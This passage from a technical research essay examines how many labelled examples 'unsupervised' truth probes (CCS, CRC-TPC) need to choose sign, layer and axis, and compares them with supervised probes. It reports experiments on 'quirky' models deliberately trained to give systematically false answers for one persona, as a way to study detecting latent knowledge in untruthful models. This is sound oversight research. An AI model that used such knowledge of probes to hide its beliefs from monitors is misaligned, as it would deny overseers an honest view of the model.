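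The sign is always one bit, but the number of labels needed to choose it depends on the probe's accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10 labels are enough to keep the risk of a wrong sign below 5% for a probe with 90% accuracy. For a probe with 55% accuracy, the bound requires about 600.

To choose among $K$ axes, one can ask for enough labels to measure the accuracy of every axis to within $\varepsilon$. The chance of a larger error on any of them is at most $2Ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, so a 5% risk requires

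$$n = \frac{\ln(40K)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this comes to about 740 labels for one axis, 1,430 for 32 and 1,890 for 320. The chosen probe's accuracy is then within ten percentage points of the best available. Going from one axis to 320 raises the information from 1 bit to 9.3 bits but multiplies the number of labels by only 2.6.

Detecting small differences in accuracy takes many more labelled examples. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, used the same inequality for image classifiers that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. They calculated that measuring an error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 20,000 validation examples. Many of the methods they compared differed by about that much or less. In their experiments, a validation set of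 100 examples, a tenth the size of the labelled training set, was too small to tell the methods apart, even when every method was tested on the same examples. Choosing a sign takes fewer labels because the two options usually differ widely in accuracy. If one orientation is 80% accurate, the other is 20% accurate.

Small validation sets can still help with tuning. *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) reports that tuning on validation sets of realistic size improved test performance on all four of its datasets. A researcher may not be able to identify the best setting with such a set, but can still use it to avoid bad ones.

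### Choosing the layer

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) notes that finding a truth direction requires choosing a layer and a token position. It uses the final token, as earlier work did. Researchers more often choose the layer by performance, which requires labels.

Mallen and colleagues use validation AUROC to choose a layer. Their Earliest Informative Layer rule takes the earliest layer whose margin above 0.5 is at least 95% of the largest. The validation labels come from the source distribution, so researchers can use them to find layers that separate true from false there, but not to tell which layers will still work on Bob's hard questions. The rule's preference for early layers is meant to address this problem, and it came partly from the researchers' own results. Probes on middle layers had generalised better than probes on later layers, which sometimes followed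 the model's false answers. The researchers needed correct labels for Bob's questions to see this pattern. The bit count for a single probe leaves out the influence that labels have on the method before anyone fits the probe.

Canavan and colleagues define unsupervised elicitation as using no ground-truth labels, but they used some to choose both the layer and the sign of each unsupervised probe. They chose the layer where CCS performed best on the original GSM8K problems, before they added any distracting features.

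Choosing a layer can also inflate the reported score, including for supervised probes. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which looks for signs of correct answers in the activations of diffusion language models, chooses the layer with the highest AUROC and reports that same AUROC. Cho, Wu and colleagues measured this bias for supervised probes of answer correctness in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) by choosing the layer on one part of the data and evaluating it on another. The effect was small for these probes. The AUROC changed by 0.005 for Qwen2-7B, where the probe scored 0.94, and by 0.026 for GPT-2-Large, where it scored 0.84.

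### Choosing the axis

Choosing a sign doesn't help if the probe is on the wrong axis. On COPA, Schouten and Bloem's leading axis separated pleasant answers from unpleasant ones. Their second axis predicted the right answer 70% of the time, compared with 68% for the best of 30 CCS runs. To use it, a researcher would have to choose between two axes and between two signs, which takes two bits of information.

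There was some sign of this in the eigenvalues, which are computed without labels. If the contrast pairs isolate a single feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the others, as it was for a set of Amazon reviews. On COPA, the first two were both clearly larger than the rest. That suggests there are two candidate features, but it doesn't show which one is truth.

Schouten and Bloem also measured the accuracy of the first five principal components of the differences within pairs. CRC-TPC uses only the first. These are some of the datasets on which another component did better:

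| Dataset and token | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, full stop | 56% | 52% | 56% | 94% | 55% |
| Cities, full stop | 51% | 97% | 58% | 46% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 53% | 92% | 49% | 54% | 50% |
| COPA, answer word | 54% | 71% | 52% | 60% | 50% |
| RTE, answer word | 49% | 68% | 60% | 53% | 58% |

On the comparisons dataset, with activations taken from the full stop, using the labels only to choose the sign of the first component gives a probe that is barely better than guessing. Using them to choose among all five components as well takes 3.3 bits instead of one and raises accuracy to 94%. With activations taken from the answer word, the first component was already 100% accurate, so the extra bits would not have improved accuracy.

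A better unsupervised objective can replace the extra bits. Without using labels to find the axis, CCS typically reached 92% on the full-stop activations for comparisons, and Schouten and Bloem's two eigenvector methods reached 93% and 94%.

### Twenty orthogonal probes

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger asked how many other axes work about as well as the one CCS finds. Roger ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new weight vector to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. When the probes were trained on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. For UnifiedQA, it was 92% for the first probe and 91% for the second.

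Picking one of these 20 axes and its sign would take $\log_2 40$, or 5.3 bits. Roger argued that one needs at least 20 bits, because combinations of good probes are often good probes too. If each of the 20 axes can be either in or out of a sum, there are $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million. The evidence that combinations work came from earlier experiments that Roger did not include in the post. Roger was challenging Burns's hope that a language model would have only a few truth-like features, so that a few extra bits would be enough to identify its beliefs.

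Burns replied in a comment that what matters is how many of the directions are functionally different. If all 20 divide statements into the same two groups, they are equivalent for answering questions. Burns's best guess was that true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, which many boundaries could separate in a space with so many dimensions. In an example from the same discussion, every true statement is at $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ and every false one is at $(-1, -1, \dots, -1)$. Each coordinate is then a perfect classifier, and all of them give identical answers even though their directions are perpendicular to one another.

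Roger's figures give Burns some support. If two probes are wrong on 8% and 9% of the questions, they can disagree on at most 17%, even though their weight vectors are perpendicular. Roger also found that removing the difference between the class means from the activations reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign that there is functionally only one truth-like direction, but another commenter suspected that it was mostly a fact about linear algebra, since artificial data behaved the same way.

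Both could be right about different questions. Two probes that agree on ordinary questions might disagree on ones that people cannot answer, and the choice between them would then matter. Labels could not settle that choice, because probes that give the same answer to every labelled question have the same validation accuracy, however many labels there are. Roger's 20 bits would have to come from questions on which the probes disagree, and those may be the ones for which nobody has reliable labels.

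### What the labels achieve in training

If labels are available, a researcher could use them to train the probe instead of only orienting it. Mallen and colleagues compared the two approaches on their quirky models, which answer truthfully for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob. They report the share of a performance gap that each probe recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceil}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

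Here $A$ is the probe's AUROC on Bob's hard questions. The ceiling, 0.87 on average, comes from probes trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts. The floor, 0.53, comes from probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. A probe that recovers half of the gap between floor and ceiling has an AUROC of about 0.70.

| Probe | Fitted on | Gap recovered | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
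| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| CRC-TPC | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| CRC-TPC | All questions | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| CCS | All questions | 0.15 | 0.58 |

The supervised probes did better even though Bob's hard questions differed from their training data in difficulty and character. They also used far more labels, up to 4,000 for each probe. CCS and CRC-TPC needed labels only to choose the sign and the layer, and a few dozen could have determined the sign in most cases. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of thousands of training labels, but it doesn't show how well a supervised probe would do with a few dozen.

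The last two rows are more damaging to the case for unsupervised probes. The supposed advantage of these probes is that they can train on questions nobody can label, including the hard ones on which people want to use them. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS and CRC-TPC on these questions, both methods got worse, even though the researchers used the correct answers to choose the sign. They concluded that the methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". One possible reason is that a training set with both Alice and Bob contains more features besides truth that could satisfy the objective.

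The result depends on the prompts. In a test on Mistral 7B, Mallen and colleagues put varied prompts into a standard frame that ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct. CRC-TPC then recovered 0.67 of the gap when fitted on all questions and 0.64 on only Alice's easy ones. Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered about the same, 0.65. CCS still did worse when fitted on all questions (0.39) than on only the easy ones (0.52).

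Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiment with two models of about three billion parameters. One was a transformer, the standard design for language models, and the other was Mamba, a recurrent network. These are the average AUROCs on Bob's hard questions:

| Probe | Fitted on | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 0.76 | 0.71 |
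| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| CCS | All questions | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| CRC-TPC | Alice's easy questions | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| CRC-TPC | All questions | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The paper's summary gives 0.52 for logistic regression on the transformer, but its results for the individual datasets average 0.71. CCS again did much worse when fitted on all questions, while CRC-TPC dropped by only 0.02. Supervised training also had a smaller advantage than in the original study, and almost none for the transformer.

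In the original experiments, CCS and CRC-TPC rarely switched from tracking the truth to tracking the model's upcoming output, so their AUROC on Alice's easy questions was a good predictor of their AUROC on Bob's hard ones. Supervised probes were less predictable and needed a careful choice of layer. Mallen and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of direction the unsupervised objectives favour, and suggest that a supervised method that favours such directions might do better than either type of probe.

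EleutherAI tried something similar with VINC-S, whose objective can include a supervised term. The team tested it on the quirky models and averaged the transfer AUROC over all layers, using prompts in a standard frame:

| Objective | Transfer AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Supervised term only (difference of means) | 0.63 |
| CRC-TPC | 0.611 |

The best settings all included the variance term and left out negation consistency, though EleutherAI described all the effects as small. The supervised term helped somewhat, but no more than variance did when the team combined either with paraphrase invariance. The 0.648 may be slightly too high, because the team picked the best settings using the transfer results themselves. Picking them this way requires labels for Bob's hard questions, even when the settings give the supervised term no weight.

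### Equal label budgets

A fairer comparison would give both methods the same small number of labels. One would train on all of them, and the other would use them to choose the sign of an axis it had found without labels.

A simple model shows what to expect. Suppose that activations vary equally in 100 dimensions, and that the means of two equally common classes are $D = 2$ standard deviations apart. The best possible probe then has an AUROC of 0.92. A supervised probe that uses the difference of means has to estimate all 100 entries of its weight vector from $n$ labels. If $\theta$ is the angle between its estimate and the true direction, then approximately

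$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 4d/(nD^2)}}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D\cos\theta}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

with $d = 100$. Now compare it with an unsupervised axis that has an AUROC of 0.80 when correctly oriented, and take its sign from the same labels:

| Labels | Difference of means | Unsupervised axis with labelled sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
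| 100 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The right-hand column includes the small risk of choosing the wrong sign. The unsupervised probe is ahead at first because it needs labels only to choose its sign. It soon stops improving, while new labels continue to correct the supervised probe's axis. The two are about level at 50 labels. If the unsupervised axis had an AUROC of only 0.65, the supervised probe would be ahead from the start.

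Cho and colleagues tested a supervised rule that classifies an answer by whether its activation is closer to the mean for correct answers or the mean for incorrect ones. On TruthfulQA with GPT-2, the rule's AUROC was 0.60 with 5 labels, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. It did at least as well as a trained logistic regression probe at every label count. On Qwen2-7B, the two differed by at most half a percentage point up to 100 labels, and with 400 labels the rule reached 0.907 and the probe 0.894.

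The unsupervised features in the same paper reached 0.51 to 0.62, so on GPT-2, a probe trained on 25 labels did better than any of them. GPT-2 is a small, old model and the dataset was designed around misconceptions, and the gap might be smaller where CCS works well. Still, a supervised probe doesn't always need thousands of labels. For anyone with 100 labels for choosing a sign, a layer and a prompt, training a probe on them is also worth trying.

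### The word "unsupervised"

Researchers disagree about whether a method that needs labels at any stage is unsupervised. Burns describes CCS as "an unsupervised clustering method" that mainly aims to find two accurate groups. On this view, naming the groups is a separate step, as in any clustering problem, and one bit from the labels doesn't change how the method found them. Burns also gave little weight to the distinction between training and test data, because an unsupervised method can always train on the examples it is meant to classify. Mallen and colleagues, slightly more cautiously, call CCS "largely unsupervised".

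The opposing view is that every label counts as supervision, whatever the researcher uses it for. Oliver and colleagues argued this for semi-supervised learning. On SVHN, a standard benchmark, researchers trained on only 1,000 labelled images to imitate a shortage of labels, but tuned their methods on a validation set of about 7,000. In a real application, people with that many labels would train on them.

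They also found that earlier papers had often compared well-tuned semi-supervised methods with weak supervised baselines. One had reported that unlabelled images cut the error rate from 34.85% to 12.36% on another benchmark. When Oliver and colleagues tuned the baseline and the same semi-supervised method equally, the reduction was much smaller, from 20.26% to 16.37%.

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) applied the same criticism to few-shot learning, in which a language model learns a task from a handful of examples. Researchers had often used large labelled sets to choose the wording of the prompt. Perez and colleagues argued that such methods should be compared with supervised methods that use the same total number of labels, including those for validation. They were also sceptical of researchers who reported using no validation set, because they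 found it hard to see how anyone could have designed such sophisticated algorithms without one.

Their experiments show that a small number of bits can be valuable and can take many labels to get right. They had about 12 prompts to choose from for each type of fact, so the choice carried at most 3.6 bits on average. Choosing with five labelled examples gave accuracy 5 to 7 percentage points lower than with the best prompt according to held-out examples, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one.

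The criticism applies most clearly when labels are used to choose a probe's layer, prompt or axis. It is weaker when they are used to choose only the sign, because that usually takes few labels. Semi-supervised and few-shot methods aim to use fewer labels, whereas unsupervised truth probes are used mainly because the labels may be wrong. Labelling mistakes can't affect an axis that was fixed before anyone looked at the labels, although the axis can still be given the wrong sign.

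This protection against label errors weakens if the labels also choose the axis. Suppose people mislabel 10% of the validation questions because of a shared misconception. An axis that perfectly tracks the truth agrees with 90% of their labels, and one that tracks what people believe agrees with all of them. The labels will still give the truth axis the right sign. But if the researcher also uses them to choose between the two axes, which takes just one more bit, the researcher will pick the one that tracks human belief.

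It is therefore reasonable to call the fitting of a CCS probe unsupervised, but not the whole procedure. A description such as "fitted without labels, with the sign and layer chosen on 200 labelled easy questions" is more informative than "unsupervised" or "supervised", and lets readers identify a fair supervised baseline.
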